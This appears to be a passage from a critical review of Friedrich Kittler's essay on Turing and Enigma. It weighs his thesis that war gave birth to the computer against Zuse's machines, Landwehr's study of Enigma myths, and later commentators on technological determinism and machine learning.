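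The claim about supersets is even weaker. The Poles already had replicas that could do everything an Enigma could, but these were no use without the key. The Allies found keys by exploiting flaws in the cipher and the habits of its users. No machine, however powerful, can break a cipher if its key is truly random, as long as the message, and used only once. Claude Shannon proved this in a 1949 paper that Kittler cites in his lecture. On whether codebreaking decided the war, Copeland reports an estimate by Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, that breaking Enigma may have shortened the war in Europe by some two years. That would be a large effect, but the estimate assumes that the Allies would have won anyway.

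Heilmann and Schröter accept Kittler's idea of escalation but not that war must drive it. They agree that technologies often develop in response to each other, but argue that commercial competition can produce the same effect. One of their examples is Kittler's own observation that television ran at 50 pictures a second in Europe and 60 in North America because of the mains supply rather than human vision. They also attribute the recent boom in machine learning to the flood of data from networked computers, which made the technique both possible and necessary without requiring military involvement.

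### The computer in the Berlin flat

The best-known counterexample to the war thesis is the German engineer Konrad Zuse, who built a series of computers, the Z1 to the Z4, between 1936 and 1945. Thomas Goldstrasz and Henrik Pantle, in *Computers During World War Two* (1997), cite him against the version of the thesis in *Grammophon Film Typewriter*. They argue that if one man in Britain arrived at the computer because of the war and another in Germany did so in spite of it, the war was a coincidence. They also say that the Nazis never seriously exploited Zuse's machines, which remained civilian equipment throughout.

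The first part of this objection is correct, since Zuse started the Z1 in his parents' flat in 1936 and had it working to some extent in 1938. But "civilian throughout" goes too far. Zuse worked for the Henschel aircraft company, the German aviation research institute helped to pay for the Z3, and he built special calculators for the production of Henschel's glide bombs. Allied air raids also destroyed several of his machines.

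Kittler's thesis combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, that the war caused the computer, is false. Turing described the universal machine in 1936 to answer a question in logic, and Zuse began building his machine the same year. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry started an electronic machine for solving equations before the war, and the war kept them from finishing it.

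Kittler has a good case for the second claim, that the war sped up the computer's development. Flowers built Colossus in less than a year, and the American army paid for ENIAC, a much larger electronic calculator completed in 1945. Kittler's account of radio shows the same pattern. The inventor Reginald Fessenden made a broadcast in 1906, but Kittler argues that mass production had to wait for the First World War, when the number of German army wireless operators rose from about 6,000 to about 190,000. This is evidence that war sped up development, but not that it led to the invention. Secrecy also slowed development, since engineers outside a small circle could learn nothing from Colossus for thirty years.

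Kittler is also rather loose with dates. The 1986 book dates storage media from the American Civil War and transmission media from the First World War, but the Turing essay dates them from the First and Second World Wars respectively. In the 1998 lecture he calls television the civilian twin of the Second World War's radar screens, although the BBC had opened a regular television service in 1936. Goldstrasz and Pantle accept that war is especially likely to produce new media, because each side must keep replacing codes that the other may have cracked. Their only objection is that peacetime produces new media too, which seems about right.

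The third claim, that war shaped what computers were for, is the most interesting and the hardest to test. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung makes a moderate version of this claim, arguing that the war "amalgamated" three of Turing's achievements and so brought the beginnings of the computer and of artificial intelligence together. This is convincing for Turing, but codebreaking was one purpose among several for computers in general. The army wanted ENIAC for artillery tables, and Zuse wanted relief from engineering calculations. Military influence also changed form. Kittler reported in 1998 that the US Army had given up its dream of having the best computers built for its own use and now bought them on the open market like everyone else.

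## How commentators have used the essay

Few commentators quote the Turing essay itself. The clearest exceptions are Dominik Landwehr's book on Enigma and Heilmann and Schröter's 2024 survey of Kittler's middle period. A larger group argues with Kittler about war and computers in general, and takes his position from *Grammophon Film Typewriter*, which covers much of the same ground and appeared in English in 1999, fifteen years before the essay. Goldstrasz and Pantle, for example, work from the book. Their objection isn't evidence of how anyone has read the essay, though it applies there too, since Kittler makes the same claim in both places.

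### A specimen of Enigma talk

*Mythos Enigma*, Landwehr's doctoral thesis at Basel, grew out of a newspaper article about Switzerland's wartime use of the Enigma machine. To find out why people keep telling the machine's story, Landwehr interviewed veterans, historians and collectors, and studied novels, films, museums and computer simulations. He quotes Kittler's essay twice, citing pages 194 and 195 of *Arsenale der Seele*, which Kittler edited with Landwehr's supervisor, Georg Christoph Tholen. The essay's date is disputed, but these citations make 1989 more likely, because Tholen commented on the thesis chapter by chapter, and he and Landwehr are unlikely to have both missed a wrong reference.

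In his introduction, Landwehr uses Kittler's sentence about the two typewriters as an example of how people tell the story of breaking Enigma. He compares it with a thriller by Robert Harris whose hero finds Enigma beautiful, and with a television interview in which the engineer Tony Sale calls the codebreaking a victory of the mind over weapons. He also quotes a passage from Jochen Hörisch's history of media that moves quickly from a captured German ship to Turing's genius, and he describes the passage as almost breathless. Landwehr concludes that people who tell the story are tempted to use metaphors and inflate it, but have to cut it short because it is so complex.

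Kittler's sentence fits this description well. The two typewriters are a metaphor, and Kittler signals that he is shortening his account with "um es kurz zu machen" ("to keep it short"). Landwehr omits two more parts of the sentence when he quotes it.

He identifies the "secret writer" for his readers but doesn't ask whether the sentence is true, because he wants to know what such stories do for the people who tell them.

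### What Landwehr means by a myth

Landwehr uses "myth" to mean more than a false story. He takes part of his concept from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who described myths as stories with a very stable core and plenty of variation at the edges. Blumenberg also thought that people tell stories to drive something away, which may be only boredom but in serious cases is fear.

The other part comes from the French critic Roland Barthes, who called myth a second language built on top of the first. An Enigma in a museum case is a cipher machine, but a visitor may also take it as a sign of what clever people can do against a stronger enemy. According to Barthes, myth distorts the meaning of an existing statement without hiding anything.

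By the book's conclusion, the *Schlussbetrachtung*, Landwehr has identified the story's stable core, in which ingenious people break a secret machine and so help to defeat a superior enemy, and good wins over evil. In his account, the story consoled Britain for the loss of its world power, and in the 1970s it suited a public that the Cold War had made receptive to spies. He adds that anyone can understand Enigma's wheels, whereas modern cryptography is hard to picture. He calls the story an origin myth of the world that came out of the ruins of the Second World War, with Turing as its tragic hero.

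Much of Kittler's essay is a version of this origin myth, with the poisoned apple, the long secrecy and the birth of the computer in the struggle between two machines. Landwehr also warns against telling the history of technology as steady progress towards the computer, which Kittler does when he presents the computer as the end of media history. Landwehr suggests talking about "information-processing machines" instead, a term that is uglier but more neutral.

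Kittler leaves out good and evil. He describes two typewriters facing each other, and nothing in that description indicates which side ought to win. Landwehr observes that people argue about the ethics of the V2 rocket but hardly ever about the ethics of Enigma, although the machine was part of the Nazi apparatus and the German railways, which carried people to the death camps, had their own version of it. Kittler at least treats cipher machines as part of the machinery of killing, but his symmetrical description also leaves out what the messages were about.

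In his foreword to the book, Tholen may be correcting Kittler, his former co-editor. He writes that the heroic story of secret writers and coding machines as weapons, with its single cause, is itself a myth. He doesn't name Kittler, but "secret writers" and "weapons" are typical of Kittler's vocabulary.

### Landwehr's verdict on the war thesis

Landwehr sets aside the question of truth in his introduction, but some sixty pages later he asks whether Kittler was right that the Second World War gave birth to the computer. He quotes the thesis from *Grammophon Film Typewriter*, not from the essay, and concludes that Kittler appears to be right, even if this was not always clear in every part.

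His evidence supports only a weaker claim. He follows the French philosopher Pierre Lévy in placing Enigma and its decipherment outside the main line of computer development, and notes that the German army's weapons office refused to pay for Zuse's project. Because the Bletchley machines stayed secret, only the experience of the people involved survived, above all that of Turing, Flowers and the mathematician Max Newman, who had proposed a machine to attack the Lorenz cipher.

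Landwehr also mentions public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British government cryptographers discovered it but could not publish, so American researchers had to reinvent it in the 1970s. All this shows that the war trained some of the people who later built computers, and secrecy then wasted much of what they had learned.

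Landwehr's case is stronger on the American side. The mathematician John von Neumann was working on the atomic bomb when he wrote his 1945 design for EDVAC, a computer that would keep its program and data in the same memory, as most later computers do. Landwehr credits many of the design's ideas to the engineers John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert. The design connects the war to the modern computer much more directly than the Bombe does, though it shifts the focus away from Turing and Bletchley.

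Landwehr also approves of Lévy's general picture of computer history as a torn net of inventions, in which everyone reinterprets what others have left behind and nobody is strictly a founder. It is hard to hold this view and also agree with Kittler, who traces the computer back to one paper by one man, and Landwehr doesn't try to reconcile the two.

### Did Enigma calculate language?

The second passage Landwehr quotes describes how Enigma works. Kittler writes that the machine offered "all the joys" of combinatorial mathematics. He says its wheels moved like clock hands and returned to their starting position only after 26⁷, or eight billion, letters.

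Kittler's figure of 26⁷ positions is too large by a factor of 26⁴, or 456,976. Three wheels have only 17,576 positions between them, and reaching 26⁷ would take seven wheels, all of them turning. Landwehr prints the figure without comment, which shows a drawback of asking only what purpose a story serves.

Landwehr uses the passage to support his own argument that Enigma and the Bombe brought machines into the field of writing, and therefore of language. In his view, somebody "calculated" language for the first time, though in a very small way. Other early calculating machines produced tables for the artillery, but the Bombe searched combinations of letters, so he compares it with the punched-card machines that Herman Hollerith built to sort the American census of 1890.

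This is the most productive use anyone has made of the essay, and Kittler's text supports the part about letters. The step from letters to language is less secure. Enigma replaces letters in the same way whether they spell an order or nonsense, and the Bombe needed people to guess the German words first. Kittler would not have seen a gap because he had already equated language with the discrete signs a machine can process. A reader who doesn't share that assumption can still accept that the codebreakers combined machine search with human knowledge of German.

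### The collected edition and its reviewers

The 2013 collection brought the essay to many more readers, but reviewers tended to write about other things. Winkler (2015), in *Media Technology as a Blessing or a Curse?*, mentions Kittler's pieces on Goethe, rock music, Pynchon and software but does not mention Turing. Jahraus (2014), in *Friedrich Kittler. Paranoia und Theorie*, focuses on the quarrel between Kittler and traditional literary critics, in which each side suspected the other of paranoia, and on how Kittler reinterpreted Foucault's idea of discourse in terms of technology.

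Gumbrecht's afterword treats the three parts of the collection as phases of Kittler's thought. Winkler reports that the German table of contents uses them as headings and that the English edition omits them. Gumbrecht writes that the middle phase, which includes the Turing essay, "steers toward an apocalyptic ground zero," and he finds the last phase more comforting.

This fits the essay's mood, but an apocalypse is an end, and Kittler's story of Turing doesn't really have one. The invention passes from the British to the Americans, and the computers end up in department stores. The idea of an apocalypse is also a little hard to reconcile with Gumbrecht's description of Kittler as a mythographer. If the essay is partly myth, its dark ending may come as much from the form of the story as from anything Kittler had learned about computers.

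### Does technology decide everything?

Critics in Germany and the English-speaking world have made Kittler their standard example of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society and thought while people have little say. He invited this reading by opening *Grammophon Film Typewriter* with the statement that media determine our situation.

Kittler's thesis about war complicates the charge of technological determinism. Goldstrasz and Pantle read him as holding that only war releases enough energy to advance media technology. If so, technology is not the first cause, because wars have causes of their own. The essay also includes many human decisions that a strict determinist would not need, such as Truman's order to keep the codebreaking secret. But Kittler undermines this defense when he declares that true wars are fought between media and are not about people at all.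 On this view, machines cause the wars that lead to new machines, and people only operate them.

Winkler thinks Gumbrecht's afterword refutes the charge. Gumbrecht reads all of Kittler's work through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who regarded technology as a way in which the world becomes accessible to people in a given age, rather than as a set of tools. On this reading, Kittler describes the conditions under which people can come to know anything, and doesn't claim that devices force people to do things. In Winkler's summary, Kittler tells the truth about the extraordinary influence of media technology on how people and their worlds take shape.

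That is a reasonable defence of the work as a whole, though calling an influence extraordinary and true hardly refutes a critic who thinks Kittler exaggerated it. It is a much weaker defence of the Turing essay, where Kittler claims that a superset of algorithms decided the war. That is an ordinary claim about cause and effect which doesn't depend on Heidegger, and a historian can check it against the evidence on fuel, factories and the Red Army.

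### Newer uses

The 2021 collection *Operation Valhalla*, edited and translated by Ilinca Iurascu, Geoffrey Winthrop-Young and Michael Wutz, contains eighteen of Kittler's essays, lectures and interviews on war and media from 1985 to 2009. Four come from his archive, including a world-war history of radio drama. English readers interested in Kittler's work on war now have a whole book to choose from, which may be another reason they seldom single out the Turing essay.

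Heilmann and Schröter apply the essay to the present, starting from its idea of escalation to give a peacetime account of the boom in machine learning. Their account is a better explanation than Kittler's own, but it gives up the part of his theory that he cared about most. His escalation requires an enemy in war, which they replace with a flood of data, a problem to deal with.

The Berlin media theorist Wolfgang Ernst has gone back to Turing to write about current AI. In his collection of notes, *Radikal medienarchäologische Erdung von 'Künstlicher Intelligenz'*, he promises to ground artificial intelligence in its machinery and to answer the "metaphysics" of deep learning by staying close to the technology. In one heading, he treats Turing "as Op(f)er and as machine", a pun on the German words for opera and victim, and calls for automatisms in place of narrative.

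Ernst's approach is close to Kittler's programme, but stricter. Kittler also wanted to talk about machines, yet his essay begins with Turing as a schoolboy covered in ink and keeps the poisoned apple. He needed the life story that Ernst's heading leaves out, and that story is probably what most readers remember.

### Is the essay a warning?

Today the title "The Artificial Intelligence of World War" sounds like a warning, as do parts of the essay. In these parts, weapons become subjects, a cruise missile flies towards Kiev, and the Pentagon keeps the latest machine intelligence to itself.

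Yet Kittler's work is mostly descriptive. *Friedrich Adolf Kittler, 1943–2011*, Gill Partington's obituary, defines his task as describing in detail how technologies emerged and how they are built. His 1998 lecture, published by Ars Electronica (1998), has the same tone. He sounds more amused than alarmed when, after tracing computer intelligence to the simulation of an enemy, he asks whether it is any wonder that von Neumann turned the war game back into symbols, replacing the Prussian officers' sand table with the matrices of game theory.

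A warning also needs somebody who could act on it. In Kittler's account of escalation, each machine is a response to an earlier one, so it is unclear whom he could warn or what they should do. The more one accepts the charge that Kittler is a determinist, the less sense it makes to read the essay as a call to stop or slow down.

Landwehr mentions two familiar plots about new technology, taken from the media scholar Bernhard Debatin, in which the invention either becomes a universal helper or turns on its makers. Kittler's essay follows neither. In it, machines count as subjects because they can carry out conditional orders, which they do for the armies that own them. Anyone who cites the essay as an early warning about AI escaping human control reads something into it. The essay offers more to readers worried about states secretly building such machines to use against each other. Kittler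 criticises defence ministries for this secrecy.

Kittler does not exactly welcome intelligent machines, but he plainly enjoyed them, and he writes of "all the joys" of combinatorial mathematics in an enemy cipher machine. He went much further in a late essay from 2008, which Winkler quotes, writing that the computer's alliance of physics and logic "has taken the place of the gods who have fled far away". The only gods in the Turing essay are the one who separates day from night at the beginning and the goddess at Bletchley Park, who was probably never there.
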